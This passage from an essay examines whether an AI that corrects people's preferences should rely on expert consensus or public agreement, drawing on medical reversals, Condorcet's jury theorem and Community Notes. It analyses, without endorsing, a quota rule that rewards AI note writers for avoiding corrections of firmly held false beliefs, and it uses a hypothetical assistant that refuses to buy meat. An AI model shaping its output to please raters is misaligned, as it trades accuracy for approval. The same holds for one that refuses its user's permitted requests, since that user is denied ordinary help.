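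Reviewing the literature avoids relying on who answers a survey, but the result still depends on which papers are counted. John Cook and colleagues examined the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers in 2013. About two-thirds took no position on what causes global warming, and 97% of the rest endorsed a human cause. An AI that simply counted endorsements would find that only about a third of all the papers endorsed a human cause. The 97% figure is the better summary, because a paper on rainfall doesn't need to restate the cause of warming, just as a paper on surgery doesn't need to restate that germs cause infection.

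The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, rates its confidence in a finding by the quality and consistency of the evidence, not by counting the experts who agree. Its scale has five steps, from very low to very high. When the panel can estimate a probability, it uses fixed terms, such as "very likely" for at least 90%, "likely" for at least 66% and "unlikely" for at most 33%.

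These terms are more useful to an AI than a statement that experts agree, but they may be too coarse for correcting preferences. All three of the invented estimates for Happyville (1%, 12% and 20%) count as "unlikely", although they lead to different decisions about the filter. When a decision depends on a probability threshold, the AI needs the experts' numerical estimate and some idea of how much their estimates vary.

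Experts can also agree for reasons other than the evidence. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* draws on the political theorist Alfred Moore, who points out that experts sometimes accept a joint statement so that a group can act, even though they still have doubts. This may be sensible if they think colleagues have heard their objections fairly. But an AI that treated every signature as a separate judgment of the facts would overestimate the evidence for the statement.

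### A real consensus or a vocal group?

A language model learns from text, and the amount of text on each side of a question depends on how much people write as well as on how many experts agree. If 5% of a field dissents and each dissenter writes 20 times as much as a colleague in the majority, the dissenters produce slightly over half of the text (100 parts out of 195). To find the real balance of opinion, an AI would need a list of competent people chosen without regard to their views, and it would need to know what they all think, including those who write little.

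Even an accurate count of the experts who hold a view can mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. More followers provide no more evidence for his beliefs, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong.

His argument uses Bayesian updating, in which each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A layperson who starts at even odds should move to 3 to 1 after one endorsement. If a second, equally good expert reaches the same view through a separate experiment, the odds triple again to 9 to 1. Ten experts who worked separately would bring the odds to 59,049 to 1, but if nine of them just followed the first, the odds would stay at 3 to 1.

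In general, once a layperson knows that expert X believes a claim, expert Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y agrees given X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees given X believes it and it is false)

Y's agreement can be worthless as evidence even if Y sometimes disagrees with X. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. But Y's agreement can add some evidence even if Y doesn't work alone. Y might study X's reasons, look for flaws that X missed and find none. If Y would then agree 95% of the time when X is right and 80% when X is wrong, the agreement raises the odds from 3 to 1 to about 3.6 to 1. A separate experiment would raise them far more.

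In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2023) replies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers might sometimes count. If someone chose this guru after comparing the records of several, their choice gives a layperson who hasn't seen those records evidence that the guru is reliable. The calculation above leaves this out because it treats X's reliability as already known.

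An AI could be much better than a layperson at tracing this kind of dependence. For example, it could notice that ten reviews all rest on the same three trials, or that a widely repeated figure comes from a single old paper. It would then have to report a weaker consensus than the headcount suggests. A bias that runs through a whole field is harder to find. Goldman mentions research communities that exaggerate the strength of their evidence to win funding, and experts asked about the bias there may share it.

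### When experts disagree

Goldman's main subject is what he calls the novice/2-expert problem, in which two apparent experts contradict each other and a layperson with no confidence in their own opinion must decide which of them to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two broad ways to decide, assessing the issue oneself or assessing the people giving testimony. The first is unpromising because the layperson lacks the training that gives experts their advantage.

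Besides agreement from other experts, Goldman lists four kinds of evidence about the people:

- how they argue, including whether one keeps answering objections that the other cannot answer
- what third parties think of their competence, including the institutions that gave them their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past record

He thinks the record may be the best of these. Skill in argument can mislead because a well-coached speaker can look better informed than an expert. The risk is greater with a language model, which can write fluently on either side of almost any question. Interests are often easier to find out. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies pay to study drugs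 that already look promising, but it is large enough to give a layperson reason to check who paid.

Anderson (2011) is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily judge which scientists to trust about global warming, using four kinds of criteria.

| Criterion | What a layperson looks for |
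|---|---|
| Expertise | Training and active research in the field itself, then recognition by other researchers; a doctorate in a distant field doesn't count on highly technical questions |
| Honesty | Conflicts of interest, plagiarism, invented data, a habit of misrepresenting opponents |
| Epistemic responsibility | Willingness to share data, submit to peer review and answer objections |
| Consensus | Surveys of experts, reviews of the literature, reports by bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences |

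Her example for the third criterion is a critic of evolution who says there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils running from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the critic repeats the original claim. A reader who knows nothing about whales can still see that the critic has not answered.

This works well in such a lopsided exchange, but other parts of the scheme are hard for laypeople to use. Few people with a high-school education could detect invented data or judge whether a survey of experts used a fair sample. An AI could do more of this work for them. But many signs of expertise, such as citations, grants and prizes, reflect the opinions of other people in the field, so if most experts in a field share a mistake, they will tend to favor colleagues who make it too.

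Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until scientists reach a consensus, and then to accept it even if a handful dissent. An AI that has to recommend for or against a filter can't suspend judgment in the same way, because if it leaves people's stated preferences alone until the experts agree, it is acting on the public's estimate in the meantime.

By her criteria, the assessors in Happyville do very well, since they agree even though some had reason to hope for the opposite finding. The residents distrust the official who brought them the news rather than the assessors.

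### The people who carry the findings

Most people get expert findings from journalists, fact-checkers, campaigners and officials. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* calls these people knowledge intermediaries and distinguishes experts' trust in each other's work from the public's trust in it. Experts can look at each other's data and methods, while the public has to rely on other signs. In Happyville the experts trust the finding and the public does not, and more toxicology research would probably not change that.

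Intermediaries add errors of their own. In September 2020, the fact-checking site PolitiFact gave its lowest rating to a claim that the Covid virus was made in a laboratory. It withdrew the verdict in May 2021 because more scientists by then disputed its sources' assertion that nobody could have manipulated the virus. PolitiFact had presented an open question as closed, though the withdrawal doesn't show that the claim was true. An AI that learned from the verdict would have "corrected" people who were merely unsure.

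Fact-checkers also disagree with each other. In 2018, Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that they rarely examined the same statements. When they did, they agreed fairly well on clear truths and falsehoods but much less on statements in the middle of the scale. This suggests that their verdicts are least dependable on the claims where people most need help, although agreement doesn't measure accuracy, since two fact-checkers can agree and both be wrong.

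*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that even if an AI follows the experts directly, someone must still choose which consensuses count. The philosopher Peter Vickers has listed some scientific facts that he is confident will never change, such as that the sun is a star. Such a list is reliable but settles few political disputes, and a list long enough to settle them will include claims that experts later abandon. The paper argues for many human intermediaries who challenge one another rather than one AI that stands above them. The Reuters Institute (2026) similarly argues, about journalism, that democracy requires adversarial exchanges rather than quiet consensus.

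The argument for having many intermediaries is based on principle and doesn't include measurements of how often they are right. Rival intermediaries can also spread errors as well as expose them. Still, an AI that reports what experts think is itself an intermediary, so it should at least trace a claim back to the experts and keep their stated uncertainty.

### How often does established practice turn out to be wrong?

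Medicine offers the best counts, because researchers sometimes run randomised trials of treatments that doctors already use. A medical reversal occurs when such a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser one. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) examined 3,017 trials published between 2003 and 2017 in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They set aside 1,373 trials of novel practices and 1,229 that had favourable or inconclusive results, which left 415 apparent reversals. Systematic reviews contradicted 19 of these, leaving 396.

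National guidelines recommended long compression stockings for people who had had a stroke, to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial with about 2,500 patients, clots occurred in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. Adverse events occurred in 5% of those who wore them and 1% of those who did not. Before the trial, a patient might have refused the stockings because she believed they were useless. An AI that followed the guidelines would have treated her belief as false and counted her as wanting them.

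The 396 reversals make up 13% of all the trials. But trials of new treatments can't reverse an established practice, so it makes more sense to count only the 1,644 trials of established practices, which gives 24%. Two similar studies show how much this choice matters. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) covered ten years of a single journal, and *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covered cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

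| Study | Reversals | Share of all studies of medical practices | Share of those testing an established practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 13% | 24% |
| Prasad and colleagues | 146 | 11% | 40% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 64 | 4% | 13% |

These percentages don't measure the chance that a given expert consensus is false. Researchers are more likely to test a practice that they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results, so the tested practices are not a fair sample. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established if guidelines included it or if they could show that doctors used it outside trials, even if it was not widespread. That is a much lower bar than agreement among a large majority of experts. Not all the reversals are certain, either. Systematic reviews confirmed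 209 of the 396 and were inconclusive on 109, while the other 78 had no systematic review.

Official endorsement can be weak evidence. According to *The reversal of cardiology practices*, only 11% of the recommendations in the main American heart guidelines rested on the highest grade of evidence, and 48% rested on the lowest, which includes expert opinion without trials. An AI should therefore check what evidence a consensus rests on. A consensus that follows several large trials deserves far more weight than one that formed because a treatment seemed likely to work.

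Reversal rates also don't show that laypeople would have done better. Medical researchers found all 396 reversals, and there is no count of how often patients who rejected standard treatment turned out to be right. As with the AI's own judgment, the case for deferring to experts depends on how often they are right when people disagree with them, which can't be worked out from their error rate alone.

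### A reversal from the Covid pandemic

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." The WHO believed that the virus spread mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground, so the main precautions were keeping one's distance and washing one's hands. In July, 239 scientists backed an appeal by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton for health authorities to recognise that the virus could also travel through the air in a room. The WHO accepted in April 2021 that the virus could spread this way in crowded or poorly ventilated places, and began to call it airborne that December.

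In spring 2020, an AI that took the WHO's statement that COVID-19 was not airborne as its factual standard would have told a school that wanted air filters that its concern was misplaced. If the AI corrected preferences when counting them, it would have moved the school's money from ventilation to surface cleaning.

Whether this was a failure of consensus depends on who counted as an expert. The WHO relied heavily on specialists in infection control, while many of its critics studied how particles move through air. Anderson's ranking places scientists with relevant skills from another field below those trained in the field itself, which is usually sensible. But this question belonged to both fields, and infection control had more influence over the official answer. An AI could have partly protected people by noticing that a neighbouring field with relevant knowledge disagreed, and by saying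 that airborne spread had not yet been proven, rather than that it had been disproven.

### Does knowing better give anyone authority?

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right doesn't put experts in charge. He calls the step from "they know better" to "they should rule" the expert/boss fallacy, and he replies to it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing more about nutrition than the host doesn't give a guest the right to decide what the household eats.

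Estlund holds that authority over people needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. "Qualified" excludes mad or vicious views, since otherwise a single bigot could veto any government. But it includes the views of reasonable people who distrust a proposed group of experts. Educated people might know more on average but share biases from their class or race that do more harm than their knowledge does good. A person can reasonably worry about this without being able to prove it.

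The objection is weak against correction in conversation, where the expert only advises. It is much stronger against correction in the count, because the residents have to live with the result even if they don't accept the experts' view.

An expert could reply that she supplies only a probability and the residents' own values determine what follows from it, so she isn't asking to be boss. Estlund's main target is rule by people who claim to know what is just or good, while the expert claims to know only the water's effects. She could add that the decision has to use somebody's probability. If the town uses the majority's figure, a household that accepts the experts' finding must pay for a filter because of a belief it rejects, and it could ask what gives its neighbours the authority to impose that.

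Estlund defends democracy on the grounds that its procedures tend to make better decisions than chance and that qualified people can accept them as fair. He doesn't think a majority has authority just because it is larger. His view suggests that experts could gain the authority they lack through democratic procedures. A town can vote to let a panel of toxicologists set its safety limits, just as legislatures hand technical questions to agencies, and it can later take that power back. The panel's authority then comes from the town, which chose it for its knowledge. A developer that builds expert consensus into an AI has no such mandate from the people whose preferences the AI corrects.

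The expert's reply also assumes she contributes only a probability. If her judgment of what is "risky" includes her own values, she is deciding more than questions of fact.

### Public error or a different value?

In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared its experts' ranking of environmental problems with the public's. Radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents were among the public's greatest health concerns, but the experts didn't rank either of them. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses, ranked high with the experts and near the bottom with the public. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a review of the psychologist Paul Slovic's work, opens with this example.

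Slovic thinks much of the gap comes from a difference in values. Experts tend to count expected deaths, while ordinary people also care whether a risk is dreaded, potentially catastrophic, unfairly distributed, involuntary, uncontrollable, new or a threat to future generations. He calls this a "rival rationality" that deserves respect. If he is right, an AI that replaced the public's ranking with the experts' would be replacing the public's values as if they were errors.

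Sunstein accepts that such factors matter but doubts that they explain most of the disagreement. Slovic's participants rated each hazard on factors that the researchers had listed, and people may well give bad ratings on every scale to a hazard that they already think kills many people. The factors alone also don't easily explain the rankings. Out of 90 hazards, people ranked smoking 9th and marijuana 85th, though smoking is about as voluntary. They ranked pesticides 7th and X-rays 30th.

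His rival explanation is that people get the numbers wrong. Slovic's own studies found that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate deaths from asthma and diabetes. People may also overlook one side of the question. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts thought the risk was small, and changed their minds when they learned that the work would close the schools for weeks. They might not have considered closures before, so their estimate of the danger need not have changed.

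Experts have biases too. Slovic found that industry toxicologists were far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities, although Sunstein notes that both groups were much closer to each other than to the public. Sunstein also calls experts "genuinely obtuse" if they consider only the number of lives at stake. He thinks it is reasonable to give extra weight to risks that are hard to avoid, involve great suffering or fall mainly on children, and he wants policy to reflect people's values to the extent that they still hold them after reflection.

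To find out which explanation is right, Sunstein proposes asking people how many deaths they expect from each hazard. If their estimates match the experts' but their rankings don't, values probably explain the difference. If their estimates are wrong and consistent with their rankings, error might explain it. But this test can't fully separate values from error, because fear can inflate an estimate. Slovic found that information about a product's benefits changes people's view of its risks, which suggests that a general feeling about the product influences how they judge both.

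A more direct test is to specify the numbers and ask about the trade-off. In an example with invented figures, a county can afford either to remove a waste site or to deal with radon in houses, and residents prefer to remove the waste site. They believe the site causes 20 deaths a year and radon causes 10. Experts agree about radon but estimate that the site causes 2. The AI asks residents to assume the experts' figures are correct and say how many radon deaths the county would have to prevent to do as much good as preventing one death from the waste site.

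| Radon deaths equal to one waste-site death | Weight of removing the waste site (2 deaths) | Weight of dealing with radon (10 deaths) | Corrected preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | Radon |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | Radon |
| 6 | 12 | 10 | Waste site |

Residents who answer "1" preferred the waste site only because of the numbers. Those who answer "6" have a value that outweighs the error, so correcting their belief should not change their preference. Slovic and Sunstein can both be right about the residents in the middle row, who think a death from the waste site is worse, but not by enough to justify their choice given the experts' figures. In each case, the AI should take the number of deaths from the experts and the weight from the residents.

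Answers to such questions can be unstable, so the AI should ask again in different words and after people have had time to think. Some residents will refuse to assume a figure they don't believe. A person who still thinks the waste site kills 20 people a year may answer "6" to make sure the site gets the money, and the AI would then mistake distrust of experts for dread of waste.

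## Should public agreement decide?

An AI that takes its facts from experts will correct many people who don't trust those experts. It could rely on public agreement instead. One argument for this is that a large number of people are likely to be right as a group, so their agreement is evidence of what is true. Another is that people are entitled to a say in what affects them, even when they have the facts wrong. Showing that the public is often mistaken would weaken the first argument but not necessarily the second.

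In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare democratic approaches, in which the people affected decide what rules an AI should follow, with "epistocratic" ones, in which people with special knowledge decide. They discuss how an AI ought to behave, not what is true, so some of their objections are weaker when applied to questions of fact and others are stronger.

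### When is a majority likely to be right?

The mathematical case for majorities goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. His jury theorem applies to a vote between two answers, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each voter is more likely than not to be wrong, that chance falls towards zero.

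| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 101 right | Majority of 1,001 right | Majority of 10,001 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 42% | 26% | 2% |
| 51% | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 55% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If 1,001 voters are each right 51% of the time, about 510 should vote correctly, ten more than half. But chance typically moves the total by about 16 votes in either direction, so the majority is still wrong about a quarter of the time. With 10,001 voters, the expected margin over half grows to 100 votes, while the typical variation grows only to 50.

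Steingrüber and Baum point out that defenders of expert rule can use the same theorem. Eleven independent experts who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority in almost 99% of votes. Matching that would take about 13,000 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum also object that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, which is awkward for people whose reason for favouring democracy is that they doubt moral questions have correct answers. This objection doesn't apply to Happyville, because whether the water causes cancer is a factual question.

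The bigger problem is that people's errors may not be independent. Suppose each resident of a town is right 60% of the time on most questions, but only 40% of the time on the 30% of questions where a misleading news report reaches everyone. Each resident is then right 54% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a majority of 1,001 residents would be right in over 99% of votes. But the report affects everyone at once, so the majority is right only about 70% of the time, and adding voters doesn't help.

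In Happyville, the residents' unanimity is a reason to doubt their belief. If 1,000 people judged the water independently and were each right 51% of the time, they would split almost evenly. If they all agree, either nearly everyone is an excellent judge of toxicology or they took the belief from a common source, such as a newspaper, a rumour or an AI. None of them can test for cancer risk at home, so a common source is much more likely, and their 1,000 votes may provide little more evidence than one vote would.

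### Errors that most people share

In 2017, Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that promotes the use of statistics about global development, asked nearly 12,000 people in 14 countries 12 questions about the state of the world. Each question had three possible answers, so someone guessing at random would get four right on average. Hans Rosling, a co-founder of Gapminder, reported in *Factfulness* (2018) that they averaged about two correct answers. Only 7% knew that the share of people in extreme poverty had almost halved in 20 years, and only 13% knew that about 80% of the world's one-year-olds had received at least one vaccine.

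If the respondents had merely lacked information, they would have guessed, and about a third of them would have been right. They did worse than chance, so they must have shared a false belief, which Rosling attributed to an outdated and overly gloomy picture of the world. If an AI had settled the vaccination question by vote, the right answer would have lost, and more voters would have made that outcome more certain.

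A 2014 survey by the polling company Ipsos MORI found large errors in people's beliefs about their own countries too. The average French guess was that 31% of the population was Muslim, when the figure was about 8%. The psychologist David Landy and colleagues have argued that some of this error comes from a general habit of pulling uncertain estimates towards the middle of the scale, rather than from beliefs about a particular group. Averaging people's estimates doesn't remove this error, because the habit pushes them all in the same direction. The same habit would lead people to overestimate a 1% risk of illness from their water.

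These surveys show that an AI can't assume a widespread belief is probably true. It would first need to know whether the belief concerns the kind of question on which people's errors cancel out. The surveys don't show how often the public is wrong in general, because the pollsters didn't choose their questions at random. Gapminder's thirteenth question asked whether climate experts expect the world to get warmer, and 86% answered correctly.

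### Crowds and professional fact-checkers

Ordinary people do better when the task is to judge news stories. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Jennifer Allen, Antonio Arechar, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched the articles, while 1,128 American laypeople each rated some of them after reading only the headline and opening sentence. The average rating from a politically balanced group of about a dozen laypeople matched the professionals' ratings about as closely as the professionals matched each other.

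This is an impressive result for people who did no research, but matching the professionals was not an especially demanding test, since the professionals' own ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The laypeople also rated separately, so their judgements were closer to the independence the jury theorem requires than the beliefs of a town where everyone has discussed the same rumour for years.

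Crowds seem to find fresh news harder to judge. *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) had laypeople and professionals assess 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. The crowds did worse than the professionals no matter how the researchers combined the laypeople's answers, and they did best when they included only people with high political knowledge.

Both experiments measured accuracy against professional fact-checkers' conclusions. They can therefore show that a crowd is a cheap substitute for professionals, but they can't support letting the crowd overrule the professionals.

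### How Community Notes finds agreement between opponents

A majority can also be wrong because one political camp is larger than the other. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, tries to deal with this. X says it shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) explain that X adopted this rule because contributors tended to rate notes from their own side as helpful.

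The system doesn't need to ask contributors about their politics, because it infers their viewpoints from how they rate notes. *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper that takes its title from the programme's original name, describes the model. It predicts the rating that rater u will give note n, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the overall average, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
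- i_u is the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who calls almost everything helpful.
- i_n is the note's quality, which is how helpful people find it beyond what the other terms explain.
- f_u · f_n is the effect of a shared viewpoint. It multiplies the rater's position by the note's position, so it raises the prediction when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

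A computer looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty for large numbers. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty is five times heavier on leniency and quality than on viewpoint. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that the model therefore uses viewpoints and leniency to account for as much of the ratings as possible, and a note's quality score reflects only what is left. X displays a note if its quality score is at least 0.40 and marks it "not helpful" at −0.08 or below. Notes that score in between stay hidden from the public while more ratings come in.

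This example uses two notes with invented ratings and leaves out the penalty. Four-fifths of the raters belong to one camp, at position +1, and the rest to the other, at −1. The overall average is 0.3, and all raters are equally lenient.

| | Rating from the larger camp | Rating from the smaller camp | Simple average | Note's position | Note's quality | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.25 | No |
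| Note B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Yes |

Note A has the higher simple average, but only because the camp that likes it is larger. The model gives each camp's view equal weight here, so Note A's starting score is 0.55, the midpoint between 1.0 and 0.1. Subtracting the overall average of 0.3 leaves a quality score of 0.25. If a thousand more people from the larger camp praised Note A, the model's estimate of the note's position would become more precise, but the model still wouldn't display the note. Only better ratings from the smaller camp would raise its quality score enough.

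Requiring agreement between the camps removes errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share. If both camps wrongly believed that few of the world's children are vaccinated, both would rate a note saying so highly. The standard model also places everyone on a single line, so it checks only for agreement across the main division. A note could pass even if it divides people in another way, such as by whether they live near a waste plant.

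The displayed notes seem fairly accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in *JAMA* that judged 97% of a set of notes about Covid vaccines entirely accurate. That is far better than the public does on Gapminder's questions, perhaps partly because contributors have to cite a source.

That source is often a professional fact-checker. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), Borenstein, Warren and colleagues found that notes cited fact-checkers up to five times as often as earlier research had reported. Notes on posts that repeated an already documented false story were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. Community Notes is therefore partly a way of deciding which professional findings the public will accept. If platforms stop paying for fact-checks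 because they have Community Notes, as Meta has done in the United States, the notes may get worse.

### AI writers, human raters

X has let AI systems propose Community Notes since September 2025, though human raters still decide which notes appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that the company's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June 2026. In an independent count, Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator found that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of the notes visible in the first three weeks of May.

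The raters' approval also shapes what the AI writes. The company trained one of its writing models on what people had found helpful. Another model discards drafts that raters would probably reject, and a third deletes notes that get poor early ratings. The number of notes an AI writer may publish depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

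Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, describes the effect of this rule in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. Her bot began writing about health because it had to produce more. Its notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, did well, but raters reacted badly to notes saying that Covid vaccines are safe or that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer. Avoiding the false beliefs that people hold most firmly would therefore help an AI writer keep its quota, but those beliefs are often the ones that matter most for preference correction.

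### The questions that stay undecided

Over 90% of notes never reach the public, according to a study reported by Fortune (2025). For those that did, the average wait fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. It may have fallen further since, because AI writers are often the first to propose a note. Part of the problem is a shortage of raters. A note needs about ten ratings before it can count as helpful, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer.

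Other notes fail because the camps disagree. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that an update of 24,000 votes included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. One got 4.6 million views. The claim was false, and people and AI writers submitted over 50 notes saying so. None reached the required agreement, and DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* says a lack of ratings was not the problem.

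Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, looked for the same pattern across 13 countries, using 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. The model identified each country's main political division but failed to moderate the most polarising content. They attribute this failure to the design, since a note that divides the camps can't pass a test that requires them to agree.

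The missing notes would matter to an AI that corrects only beliefs that both camps reject. If a voter in Los Angeles wanted a recount only because of the rumour about the 24,000 votes, the AI would leave that preference unchanged, even though the claim was false and journalists had already checked it. Treating the absence of a note as a sign that the claim was true would be even worse.

### Are people entitled to decide even if they are wrong?

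The residents of Happyville could accept all this and still object to the Director overruling them, because it is their water and their money. On this view, public agreement deserves weight because it makes a decision legitimate, whether or not it makes the decision correct.

Steingrüber and Baum trace the argument to the lack of a theoretical justification for the rules an AI should follow. Reasonable people disagree about the rules and have no agreed method for settling the matter, so we can't defend the rules by showing that they are correct. Giving everyone affected a say is supposed to provide a political justification instead.

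This gap is often smaller for factual questions, because there are accepted ways to test whether a substance causes cancer. The ten assessors can publish their results, and other toxicologists can repeat the tests. But some of the gap remains in Happyville, since nobody can prove that the water is harmless and the residents distrust the official who tells them about the evidence.

Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of the argument is about coercion. Its defenders would have to show that an AI's rules can coerce the people who use it, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that rule by the knowledgeable could not avoid it. Steingrüber and Baum see problems with all four claims. They imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Its user isn't coerced if she can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop herself,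 but she may be if everyone has to shop through that assistant.

By this test, an assistant that corrects one user's preferences does little to coerce that user, as long as the user knows about the correction and can switch to another assistant. Happyville, by contrast, has only one Director. If he declines to install the filter, a worried household can still buy bottled water, but in the earlier example that costs 150 a year instead of 100.

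A defender of expert rule could reply that experts can write the rules for every AI without coercing anyone, as long as people can choose among several AIs with different rules and nobody has to use one they reject. This works for personal assistants but not for an AI that manages a shared water supply, where one decision has to cover everyone.

Democratic procedures also need to be justified. Somebody must decide who gets a vote, and whether a majority is enough or opposing groups must agree. Some people affected may reasonably reject those choices. Steingrüber and Baum add that people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to guide an AI. Community Notes has this problem with its undecided notes. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a mixture of expert judgment and public participation may work best, together with safeguards against any one AI becoming unavoidable.

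Even if the argument succeeds, it gives the residents authority over whether to install the filter, but not over how likely illness is. If the town votes for the filter, the Director can install it for that reason while his AI still estimates the chance of illness at 1%. A household that loses the vote would have to pay its share, but the AI would have no reason to count that household as wanting the filter. This fits Estlund's view that authority comes from a fair procedure.

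If the AI instead treated the residents' figure of 20% as true, the error would spread to other decisions. For every 1,000 households, it would tell the hospital to prepare for 200 cases of illness instead of 10. The residents' claim to control their own water supply gives the hospital no reason to prepare for the extra cases.

### What do people mean by truth?

Perhaps the public could choose the factual standard without ruling on each fact. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) provides some evidence of which standard people would choose. It analyses answers from PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49% mentioned it. The next most common, for the AI to be helpful and friendly, came from 23%. People who didn't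 mention truthfulness may still care about it, since they may not bother to ask for something they take for granted.

Most of those who asked for truthfulness only used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained what they meant wanted different things. Some asked for claims with reliable sources, preferably ones that groups of experts agreed on. Others wanted the AI to present all sides so that they could make up their own minds. A smaller group referred to science or to processes such as peer review, and some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, or objected to political correctness and censorship.

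In Happyville, these requests would produce different answers. A resident who wants what experts agree on is asking for the 1% estimate, while one who wants to hear all sides is asking the AI not to choose a figure for her. A resident who suspects that officials suppress unpopular truths may see the ten assessors' agreement as a reason for doubt. None of the definitions that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe defines truth as what most people believe, so a public asked to choose a standard might well reject public agreement.

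People also didn't always choose the accurate answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from the same project and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses had at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Another user asked whether Covid vaccines were safe and considered the correct replies propaganda. The sample is too small to show how common such choices are, but they fit Kazeev and Phan's complaint about raters.

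### The public as judge of its own beliefs

Public agreement is a circular test of public beliefs, because the AI would be asking the people who hold a belief whether it is false. In Happyville, a majority vote could correct dissenters but not the majority. Requiring agreement between camps protects the dissenters, but it also gives each camp a veto over the correction of its own mistakes, as it did in Los Angeles.

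The circularity does no harm when a mistake is rare. If one man in Happyville thinks the town's water comes from the sea, and all his neighbours know it comes from the river, their agreement is good reason to doubt him. They can see where the pipes run, and he probably misheard. But an AI rarely needs a vote to settle such cases, since experts and its own judgment would give the same answer.

An alternative is to ask people in another town, who haven't heard the rumour. They would know no more toxicology, but their errors would be more independent of the residents' errors, so their agreement might be better evidence. However, they would have no claim to decide what happens to Happyville's water. The people whose judgement may be more accurate are therefore not the people who have to live with the decision and so have a legitimate claim to make it. A deliberative poll is meant to address this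 by giving a sample of residents evidence and time to discuss it before asking for their views, but somebody still has to choose the evidence.

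## Does it help to ask what people would want if they were informed?

Political scientists have two ways to estimate what the public would want if it knew more. In a deliberative poll, they inform a sample of people and then ask for their opinions. They can also take an ordinary opinion survey and calculate how people would have answered if they had known as much as the best-informed respondents. Both methods require a source for the facts, which the philosophers who wrote about informed preferences didn't need.

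### Calculating informed opinion

The calculation has four steps.

1. Researchers ask a large sample for their views on a policy and for personal details such as age, income, education and religion. They also set a short political quiz, which in the United States might ask who the Speaker of the House is.
2. They fit a statistical model that predicts each person's view from the quiz score and the personal details.
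3. They set everyone's quiz score to the maximum, leave the other details as they are, and run the prediction again.
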